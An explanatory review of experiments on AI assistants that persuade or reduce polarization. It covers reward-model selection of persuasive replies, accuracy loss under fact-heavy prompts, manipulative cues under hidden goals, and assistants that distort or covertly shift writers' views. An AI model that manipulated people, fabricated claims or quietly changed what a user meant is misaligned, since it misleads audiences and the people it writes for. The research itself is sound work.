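# Should AI assistants for communicators aim to persuade or to reduce polarization?

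## The two aims and how each is measured

People who write for an audience, such as campaigners, health officials and journalists, now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft, reword or deliver their messages. Whoever sets up the AI can tune it to persuade the audience as much as possible or to reduce hostility between people who disagree. The same wording often serves both aims, but not always.

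Suppose a campaigner supports a ballot measure that would raise the county sales tax to pay for more buses. The campaigner pastes a letter to voters into an AI assistant and asks for a better version. The letter contains one fact, the number of routes the county has cut, and one accusation, that the measure's opponents do not care how the elderly get to a doctor.

An assistant set to persuade would probably add facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of instructing a chatbot to argue about politics, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence changed opinions most. The assistant would keep or cut the accusation depending on whether it won or lost votes.

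An assistant set to lower hostility would cut the accusation either way. It might substitute the opponents' actual reason, such as that a sales tax weighs most on poor households, and add a line on what both camps want. Researchers interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How to reduce partisan animosity* found that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about rival partisans improved democratic attitudes more than any other strategy. The remedies that *Partisan Animosity as Blame* proposes also rely largely on new information about the other party. The campaigner asked only for a "better" letter, which could mean any of these drafts.

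### Three parties

The campaigner is the communicator, the person or organization whose message the AI helps write or deliver. The voters are the audience, who did not choose the AI's instructions. The third party is the developer, the company that trains the AI and sets its defaults.

In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Iqbal, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe an advanced assistant as one that plans and acts on behalf of its user, in line with the user's expectations. Persuasion fits that description well when the user is a communicator. Voters gain from persuasion only if the measure is good for them, or if the letter gives them sound reasons they had not heard.

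Lower hostility mostly benefits the audience and everyone else who lives among both camps, but it can work against the communicator. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on politicians who stress conflict because it mirrors their voters' feelings, and on others who provoke opponents to energize their own supporters. A calmer letter would serve such campaigners less well. The developer's interests are mixed. Communicators pay for the product, but the same defaults serve campaigners on both sides of the bus measure, and the developer must also answer to regulators and the public.

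### Measuring a change of mind

Most of the evidence on both aims comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, usually for pay, and ask how far they agree with a statement, such as "the county should raise the sales tax to fund buses", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group reads a letter or talks with a chatbot, while the control group does something unrelated or nothing. Then everyone answers the question again. Since chance decided who was in each group, any other influence, such as that day's news, should affect both groups equally.

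The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average answer after the treatment minus the control group's. Hackenburg and colleagues measured it this way with 76,977 British adults, and used answers from before the treatment to make the estimate more precise. A follow-up survey some weeks later can measure how much of the effect lasts.

Researchers use "percentage points" to report two different kinds of effect. Hackenburg and colleagues use the term for steps on the 0–100 scale, while *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses it for the share of people who act. In that paper, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. Its experiments showed no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing, so a letter that shifts survey answers may not change what people do.

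Other studies report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had one group of Democrats talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican, while another group discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot. The first group then rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29.2 out of 100, and the second at 17.0. Answers within each group had a standard deviation of about 21, so the 12.2-point difference is 0.58 standard deviations.

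Points are a safer unit than standard deviations for comparing studies, because the divisor used to convert points to standard deviations can change with the design. In another study, the same researchers compared each person's answers before and after a conversation and reported a gain of 4.3 points as 0.37 standard deviations. That implies a divisor of about 12, presumably the spread of individual changes, which is narrower than the spread of answers.

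In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) puts the usual effect of an opinion piece or video advertisement at about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Chatbot conversations in the British experiments averaged around ten points. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likens that to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. Simon also points out that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Participants in these studies are paid for their attention, whereas voters can throw the letter away.

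### Measuring manipulation

A persuasive effect of ten points could come from good arguments or from lies. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since a fitness coach may cite medical evidence and shame the client in the same session. Their analysis covers AI-written campaign text that a person sends out unchanged.

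The definition of manipulation is open to dispute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes whether the target is fully aware of the influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people accept most testimony without conscious deliberation and rely on rules of thumb that are often sound, which is a problem for any test based on bypassing reason. For example, a voter who trusts a doctor's endorsement printed on the letter has not deliberated much, but few people would call the endorsement manipulative.

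*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures manipulation by having a language model check each chatbot reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency, and "othering and maligning". The accusation in the campaigner's letter would probably count as maligning. In conversations about public policy, a chatbot explicitly instructed to use such cues did so in 30.3% of its replies, while one given a hidden goal but no such instructions did so in 8.8%. Both changed participants' views on policy more than a set of printed arguments did, and their effects did not differ significantly. At least in that domain, a designer who measured only persuasion could not have told which chatbot used manipulative cues more often.

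### Measuring polarization

Affective polarization is warmth toward one's own political side minus warmth toward the other side. Survey researchers measure each feeling with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 scores 50. Issue polarization is the distance between two camps' positions on a question. Depolarization can mean a fall in either type, so a claim of depolarization is hard to interpret without knowing which one fell.

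Affective polarization can fall because people warm to the other party or because they cool toward their own. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other party, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had picked. Compared with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party and agreed, one that posed as a member of the other party and agreed reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, mostly because people warmed to the other party. One that posed as a member of their own party and disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, 2.3 of which came from people cooling toward their own party. The score improved in both cases, but a designer who wants supporters of the two parties to like each other better would hardly count the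 second result as a success.

Participants' own positions barely changed in any condition. Kim and colleagues conclude that "reducing polarization need not require persuasion". They also measured *perceived* issue polarization, which is how far apart people believe the parties are. It can shrink even when the actual distance doesn't change.

These effects tend to be small and short-lived. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pools 77 treatments and finds that they reduce animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, an effect that decays within two weeks. Lowering animosity also doesn't reliably improve other outcomes. The University of Rochester reports on a megastudy, a single large experiment, in which 23 of 25 treatments reduced partisan animosity but only five reduced support for partisan violence. One video, a montage of political violence abroad, made people less hostile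 to the other party but more willing to condone violence.

### Three messages with the same persuasive effect

Suppose the bus measure has equal numbers of opponents and supporters, with opponents averaging 30 on the 0–100 scale and supporters averaging 70. The overall mean is 50, and the issue polarization, which is the gap between the two groups' averages, is 40. We can use these figures to compare three letters.

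| Letter | Opponents | Supporters | Overall mean | Persuasive effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 30 | 70 | 50 | – | 40 |
| Moves everyone by 5 | 35 | 75 | 55 | 5 | 40 |
| Moves only opponents, by 10 | 40 | 70 | 55 | 5 | 30 |
| Moves only supporters, by 10 | 30 | 80 | 55 | 5 | 50 |

A campaign that compared the letters only by mean support would rate them equal, even though one leaves polarization unchanged, one reduces it by a quarter and one raises it by a quarter. In general, if opponents move by *o* points and supporters by *s*, the persuasive effect is (*o* + *s*)/2 and the gap changes by *s* − *o*. The persuasive effect alone therefore does not determine what happens to polarization. The gap can also narrow because the campaign loses support. If supporters drop by 10 points and opponents stay where they are, the gap is again 30.

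Coppock's experiments suggest that the first letter is the most typical. Opposing groups usually move in the direction of the argument by about the same amount, and no experiment in the book showed one group moving toward a message while the other moved away. But one group can move more than the other, which can widen the gap between them. In one experiment, people read an opinion piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, Republicans moved toward the proposal by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Coppock treats this as parallel movement. But Republicans had started a little over one point more favourable than Democrats, so the piece persuaded both sides and widened the gap by more than half a point. The estimates are rough, and in a second sample, of policy professionals, the difference was smaller (0.52 against 0.29).

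Coppock makes an exception for party cues, messages about which party supports what. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican respondents and lowers it among Democrats. If a list of party endorsements at the end of the campaigner's letter moved supporters up by 10 and opponents down by 10, the persuasive effect would be zero and the gap would grow to 60.

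### Three ways to give a model an aim

Hackenburg and colleagues used all three of the usual methods to make models more persuasive. The simplest is a prompt, a written instruction the model receives before the conversation starts. Their prompts ranged from a simple request to be as persuasive as possible to detailed strategies such as storytelling. The campaigner could type one of these.

Developers can also train a model on examples by collecting texts that did well and adjusting the model's internal settings until it produces similar ones. The team used 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from its earlier experiments.

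The last method uses a reward model, a separate model trained to predict a score. The team trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. Developers can also use such scores to train the chatbot itself. Anything the score leaves out, such as hostility or truth, does not directly affect which reply the system sends.

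All three methods can also serve depolarization. A prompt can ask for fairness to opponents, and the training examples can be letters that both camps found fair. The reward model takes more thought, because the data it needs depends on the measure. A designer can compute a shift in opinion, or a change in warmth toward the other side, from one reader's answers before and after a letter. Issue polarization is the distance between two groups' views, so a designer needs reactions from both camps to the same text to score it. A bridging score also draws on both camps, but it measures approval rather than distance, and is high only when people who usually disagree both approve of a text.

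### Accuracy as a third requirement

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to pick out every fact-checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Claim density is the number of such claims in a message or conversation. A second model, with access to web search, rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The main measure of accuracy was the share of claims rated above 50.

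An accuracy constraint is an instruction or training signal that limits the AI to claims it has reason to think are true. Developers can add one to either aim, but it does not by itself prevent paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

Neither persuading people nor reducing polarization ensures accuracy, so accuracy has to be added deliberately. Instructing one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue with facts made it more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims fell to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.

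Depolarization can rest on falsehood as well. Before the 2016 American election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve traits. While each person filled in the form, an experimenter secretly filled in a copy, moving many of the answers toward the middle, then pasted it over the original. The researchers then asked these participants to explain their overall scores, which were now mostly "open-minded", and 94% justified a position they had not taken a few minutes earlier. Their ratings of the two candidates' competence were no closer together than those in the control group.

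## Assistants that draft or reword a person's own messages

Before a message reaches its audience, an AI writing assistant can draft it from a few notes, suggest the next sentence, or reword the finished text. The communicator can reject any suggestion, so the results depend on both what the AI writes and what the communicator accepts.

### Drafting to persuade

AI-drafted messages persuade readers about as well as human-written ones. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared the two, with 17,422 participants in total. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, that interval would run from about one point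 in favour of humans to about two in favour of the AI.

The seven studies yielded twelve estimates, and roughly three-quarters of the variation among them reflects real differences between studies, not chance. Five estimates come from live conversations. The other seven come from single messages by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, all now old models. Two of the single-message estimates, with 802 and 443 participants, are for pro-vaccination messages, but the researchers asked people how effective the messages seemed and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Hölbling and colleagues caution that such ratings may overstate persuasion. Two more are for health stories by GPT-4; one study measured support for a policy (348 participants) and the other measured intention to act (386).

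When the team analyzed format, topic and model together, single messages did about half a standard deviation worse against human writers than conversations did. Twelve estimates are very few for an analysis with that many variables, and the team advises considerable caution.

An AI-written message that is only as persuasive as a human's can still change readers' attitudes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which one AI-written message shifted policy attitudes by about six points compared with a control group, close to Coppock's figure for an opinion piece. Early results did not follow the expected pattern of AI doing better against less skilled writers. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites one study in which GPT-4 beat experts such as political consultants, and another in which Claude 3 Opus did no better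 than laypeople. Three studies in that review measured whether tailoring AI messages to the reader changed attitudes more than untailored AI messages did, and none found a significant advantage.

A newer and much larger experiment compares people's own writing with AI text that they could edit. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, without being told to be persuasive, then wrote another paragraph from one of those inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

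In June 2026 the team showed a sample of these paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, who rated their agreement before and after reading. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' agreement 1.4 points further than the human ones did, a small advantage that falls within the meta-analysis's range.

The researchers also compared how readers perceived each writer from the two texts, on 20 attributes such as clarity, confidence and extremity. The AI had a 2.9-point persuasive advantage where it changed these perceptions a lot, and no significant advantage where it changed them little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that distortion drives the effect. But the AI changed perceptions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of the advantage may simply come from clearer writing.

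### Rewording to reduce hostility

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on rewording, which also introduced the method. The researchers recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 to discuss American gun policy by text. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict, then randomly assigned each pair to a treatment or control group. In each treated pair, only one person had the assistant.

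On every other turn, the assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, whatever its tone. GPT-3 then offered three new versions, each based on a technique from research on listening:

- **Restatement** repeats the partner's main point to show that the writer has understood it.
- **Validation** accepts that others may legitimately see things differently, without agreeing with them. The paper's example is "I can see you care a lot about this issue".
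- **Politeness** makes the wording more courteous.

The writer could send one of the suggested versions, edit it, or send the original. According to the paper, writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. The accepted versions contained more agreement, acknowledgement, hedging and positive emotion than the messages they replaced.

Afterwards, everyone rated the quality of the conversation, including how much they felt "heard and understood". They also answered questions on democratic reciprocity, which is the willingness to respect opponents and hear them out. The table compares people in treated pairs with people in control pairs.

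| Outcome | Partner, who received the reworded messages | Writer, who had the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | Up 4 percentage points | No clear gain |
| Democratic reciprocity | Up 2.5 points, or about 6 after four suggestions | Up by a similar amount |
| Views on gun policy | No more change than in control pairs | No more change than in control pairs |
| Nearly three months later | No lasting effect found | No lasting effect found |

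The six-point figure covers only the 44% of participants whose conversations ran to full length. It is a fair estimate only if the suggestions did not influence who stayed to the end, and Argyle and colleagues report tests that support this assumption.

None of these outcomes is affective polarization. A person can give opponents a hearing and still dislike them, and the team describes reciprocity as a possible "precursor" to lower animosity. Views on gun policy moved slightly in both groups and no further with the assistant, so there is no sign that politer wording weakened or strengthened the writer's case. A campaigner who cares only about votes would therefore have no reason to use the assistant.

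### Follow-ups to the gun-policy experiment

There appears to be no direct replication of this experiment, and no published test of its rewording method on a live platform. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still relies on the experiment as the evidence for rewording. The paper also describes a 2025 test on adhocracy+, an online participation platform, where an AI tool that recommended comments but did not reword them increased participation and made discussions seem better to users.

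The closest follow-up, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), compared two kinds of assistant. Americans discussed a divisive topic in small chat groups over four three-minute rounds and could switch groups between rounds. GPT-4o suggested messages as they typed. The researchers instructed one version to reinforce the participant's stance "even if it is divisive", and it produced lines such as "fear-driven narratives only distract from implementing real, practical solutions". The other version also received the other group members' stances, and the researchers instructed it to acknowledge those members' points and find common ground.

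The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which is higher when like-minded people cluster together. Segregation fell by 0.135 over the four rounds with the common-ground assistant, a significant improvement over groups with no assistant. It did not change significantly with the stance-reinforcing assistant, but the groups' average opinions diverged faster than without AI. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance, so almost all of the difference came from who chose to talk to whom.

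A supplementary experiment in 2026 replaced the AI with a line of on-screen advice to acknowledge others and seek common ground. The advice had no detectable effect on segregation. This suggests that people need help with wording more than they need general advice, although the comparison is weak because the advice group took part about ten months after the others. The whole study needs repeating because it had only 20 sessions per condition.

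### What the assistant does to the writer

An assistant can also change the opinions of the person using it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good, and in the other, that it is bad.

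The assistant favourable to social media and the one critical of it each roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in the post supported that assistant's position. In a later survey, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

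Laziness explains some of the effect on the posts, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant most. But those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also tended to favor its view, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant recognized that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

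That design could not show whether writing with the assistant had more effect than reading the same arguments would have. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested this in two newer experiments with 2,582 participants, some of whom were shown the suggestions as ordinary text. Writing with the assistant had the stronger effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and participants moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That would be about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Even people who accepted no suggestions shifted.

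*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that people writing with inline suggestions judge and extend the AI's ideas instead of searching their memory for their own. Even a writer who rejects every suggestion has spent the session thinking about them. Warnings did not help. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, "We told people before, and after, to be careful", but attitudes still shifted. Naaman now writes down ideas before asking an AI for help.

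The gun-policy assistant worked in that order too. It intervened only after the writer had composed a message, and it was instructed to keep the content. That may be why it did not shift writers' views. People might also hold firmer opinions on guns than on social media, but the newer experiments moved opinions on the death penalty, which are also firm.

### Whether the message still says what its author meant

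Argyle and colleagues checked that rewording left the topics of messages unchanged. But a message about background checks can stay on topic while its position becomes stronger, weaker or vaguer. Röttger and colleagues tested for such changes more directly by having 10,017 readers judge the writers from their paragraphs, without mentioning AI to them.

The AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme (out of 100) and 7.8 points more confident, but also 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. All three models distorted perceptions in largely the same ways. The distortions were about half as large when the AI reworded a full paragraph as when it wrote one from only a rating. So an assistant with no instructions about persuasion or hostility can make a message more pleasant while making the two camps look further apart.

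Something similar may have happened on Reddit. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai et al., 2026) analyzed millions of comments in the site's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. The comments also became less toxic over the same period.

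The data are observational, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate which comments involved AI. Extremity grew mostly among less active users, whose comments showed the strongest signs of AI use. Civility also improved in comments that people probably wrote themselves, which the team attributes to changing norms. Their measure of ideology compares the words in comments with speeches in Congress, so it might also detect a shift toward politicians' formal vocabulary.

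Moderate opinions seem especially hard to preserve. In *Stance Drift* (2026), Liu, Bien and colleagues gave a model a proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument. A second copy of the model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. With GPT-5.4, the second copy picked the original position 99.6% of the time for "agree strongly" but only 14.7% for "agree", with most errors toward the extreme. With default settings, none of the nine models tested preserved more than 70% of positions across 112 propositions. The model reading the argument causes some of this error, and a human asked to argue for a view they mildly hold might also sound more certain than they are.

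Other evidence suggests that AI help makes writing blander. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They found nearly 70% more neutral essays with heavy AI use. The heavy users chose to rely on the AI, so they may already have differed from the others. They may also have asked for an essay without saying what they thought, whereas the writers in Britain had stated a position.

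The same team asked models to edit student essays from 2021 and found that the edits changed the meaning even when the models were told to fix only the grammar. One student had concluded that the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turned the student's doubt about the technology into a plan for adopting it.

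Writers can catch such changes before sending, but the British writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and people in the chat-group experiment made no edits to 96% of the suggestions they used. Most of the British writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. Röttger and colleagues warned a new group about such distortions, but the warning did not reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

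Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did little better. The excess extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could be chance. Using two reward models trained on readers' ratings to choose among candidate paragraphs cut the excess to 3.4 points. One model predicted how extreme each candidate would seem, the other predicted how extreme the writer's own text would seem, and the system chose the candidate with the smallest gap between the two predictions. Hackenburg and colleagues had used this selection method for persuasion.

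But the selected paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and less confident than the AI's usual ones, because readers who find a writer clear and confident also tend to find the writer extreme. The fix would make an assistant more faithful, but users would like it less. Writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

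## Language models trained to persuade

In experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the reward model with other ways a campaign could make a chatbot more persuasive, such as paying for a bigger model or giving the chatbot information about each voter.

### Three experiments on British adults

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which gives the count of 76,977 participants. Each participant received one of 707 political statements, answered three questions about it on 0–100 scales and explained their view in writing. One of 19 models then argued for the statement over two to ten turns. Most of the control group instead chatted with an AI about topics such as cats or e-books. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven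 turns and nine minutes.

Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted people's views by 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### How the training worked

The team tried two kinds of training. In the first, a model learned to imitate persuasive conversations. To select them, the team discarded conversations with the weakest models, then predicted each remaining person's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue, their age, their politics and similar facts. It used as examples the quarter of conversations in which people's final attitudes were closer to the chatbot's position than predicted by the largest margins.

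Training by imitation made two Llama models, which anyone can download and retrain, only 0.3 points more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a large surplus can come as easily from a person who was ready to change their mind as from a skilful argument.

The second kind of training produced the reward model that chose among the chatbot's candidate replies. The team made several unfinished versions of each training conversation by cutting it off after each turn. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from an unfinished version how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which kept it from fitting the persuasion score too narrowly. In the third experiment, it chose from 20 candidates at each turn instead of 12.

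Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the Llama models' average effect of 7.3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, which is the 51% gain in the paper's abstract. This made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, even though it can run on a laptop. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference. The candidates at each turn also followed the same prompt, so a reward model that could choose between strategies as well as wordings would probably do better.

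### Size, prompts and personal information

Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. This relationship was clear among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. It also moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, which is probably the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points the team estimates a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. So an ordinary update can change how persuasive a product is, whether or not the developer intends it.

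Prompts mattered about as much as the reward model did. The models moved people 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. Telling them to use stories made no difference. Two strategies borrowed from human canvassers did worse than the plain request. Appealing to the listener's own moral values moved people 0.8 points less, and "deep canvassing", which starts by drawing out the listener's views, moved them 1.5 points less. Human canvassers may well do both better than the models did. Still, a developer who kept only the highest-scoring prompt would have dropped deep canvassing, the strategy that involved the most listening.

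Personal information added only 0.4 points. Some models received the participant's initial attitude and reasons, and some also received details such as age, education and party. The gain is real but too small for most earlier studies of tailored messages to have detected.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to claim density. Prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions and 75% among commercial models. This relationship also held when the team used participants' own ratings of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims.

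The correlation rests on only eight prompts, though, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. In one clear exception, from the third experiment, models told to stress that other people agreed with the statement made about 12 claims per conversation, against 4 with the plain request, and were 0.9 points *less* persuasive. The subject of the claims also seems to matter. The team randomized prompts rather than claims, and an instruction to supply facts may also change a chatbot's tone and structure.

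### The loss of accuracy

Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate. The table shows how each change affected persuasion and accuracy. The last four rows, from the third experiment, compare the instruction to supply facts with the other seven prompts.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, open models | +1.8 | +5.0 |
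| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Reward model, Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model, commercial models in the third experiment | +0.8 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Told to supply facts, GPT-4o (August 2024) | +1.8 | −5.1 |
| Told to supply facts, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.5 | −16.2 |
| Told to supply facts, GPT-4.5 | +5.0 | −9.8 |
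| Told to supply facts, Grok-3 | +2.8 | −28.4 |

The abstract describes the loss of accuracy as systematic. This is a fair description of the prompt's effect, since the prompt made all four of these models less accurate, but a less fair description of persuasion in general. Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate, and the reward model made commercial models slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy.

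The exact percentages also depend on an AI fact-checker. The team validated it against two professionals on 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The fact-checker's ratings of other models, especially those that made dozens of claims, are less certain.

### Whether the false claims do the persuading

The false claims might be what persuades people, or they might be a by-product of making so many claims. An accuracy constraint will lose votes in the first case but may lose few in the second.

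The team tested this by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to supply facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The model either did not follow much of the instruction or was already fabricating nearly as much without it.

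A comparison across conditions is more informative. With the total number of claims held fixed, more false claims were never associated with more persuasion. In the third experiment, each additional true claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, and the gain for a false claim was 0.30 points smaller. The penalty for false claims was much larger in the first experiment, probably because the smallest models both made more errors and argued badly.

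The results for Grok-3 are consistent with this. When told to supply facts, it made 35 claims per conversation, fewer than half of them accurate, and shifted people's views by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 made 22 claims per conversation, 72% of them accurate, and shifted people's views by 15.5 points.

The by-product explanation therefore has better support. A chatbot that has to produce two dozen facts in nine minutes probably runs out of ones it can state reliably and keeps making claims anyway. But none of these comparisons randomized the accuracy of the claims. A direct test would tell the same chatbot to use only accurate claims and measure how much less persuasive it becomes.

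The errors reach the audience even when they are a by-product. To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the team used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of model, training, prompt and personal information. Their average effect was 15.9 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

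In the same 500 conversations, people who had initially disagreed moved by 26.1 points, so those who already agreed must have moved less. If both camps on the bus measure talked to such a chatbot, issue polarization would probably fall, partly because supporters have less room to move up the scale. That would not hold if each side ran its own chatbot and reached mainly its own supporters. The surveys did not measure participants' feelings toward people on the other side, so they cannot show whether this much persuasion makes the camps more or less hostile.

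### The same instruction on newer models

The advantage of supplying facts may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about either a $15 federal minimum wage or whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The study measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, not how far they moved on a 0–100 scale.

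In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Longer exposure may explain some of the difference, since the video lasted at most a minute and the typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok 4 was generally the least. The models almost never objected to the task. In the second experiment, Claude declined to take a side in only one conversation.

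Half of the chatbots received a plain request to persuade. The others were told to rely on information, in the first experiment with the exact prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. Averaged over all models, the information prompt made no clear difference, but the average hides a split:

- GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 percentage points with the plain request to 11.0 with the information prompt. GPT-4.1's fell from 17.1 to 12.7.
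- Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3, and Grok 4's rose from 10.4 to 13.7 in the second experiment.
- Google's models went both ways, with a small gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small loss for Gemini 3.

The evidence for the losses by OpenAI's models is stronger than the evidence for the gains by other models. The losses were larger and appeared in both experiments, whereas Claude and Grok gained less than one percentage point in the first experiment, well within the margin of error.

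To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging the person to sign a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often when given the plain request. But the ratings can't show whether calls to action change attitudes, because a chatbot may suggest a petition only after the person has been persuaded. The comparison of prompts doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random.

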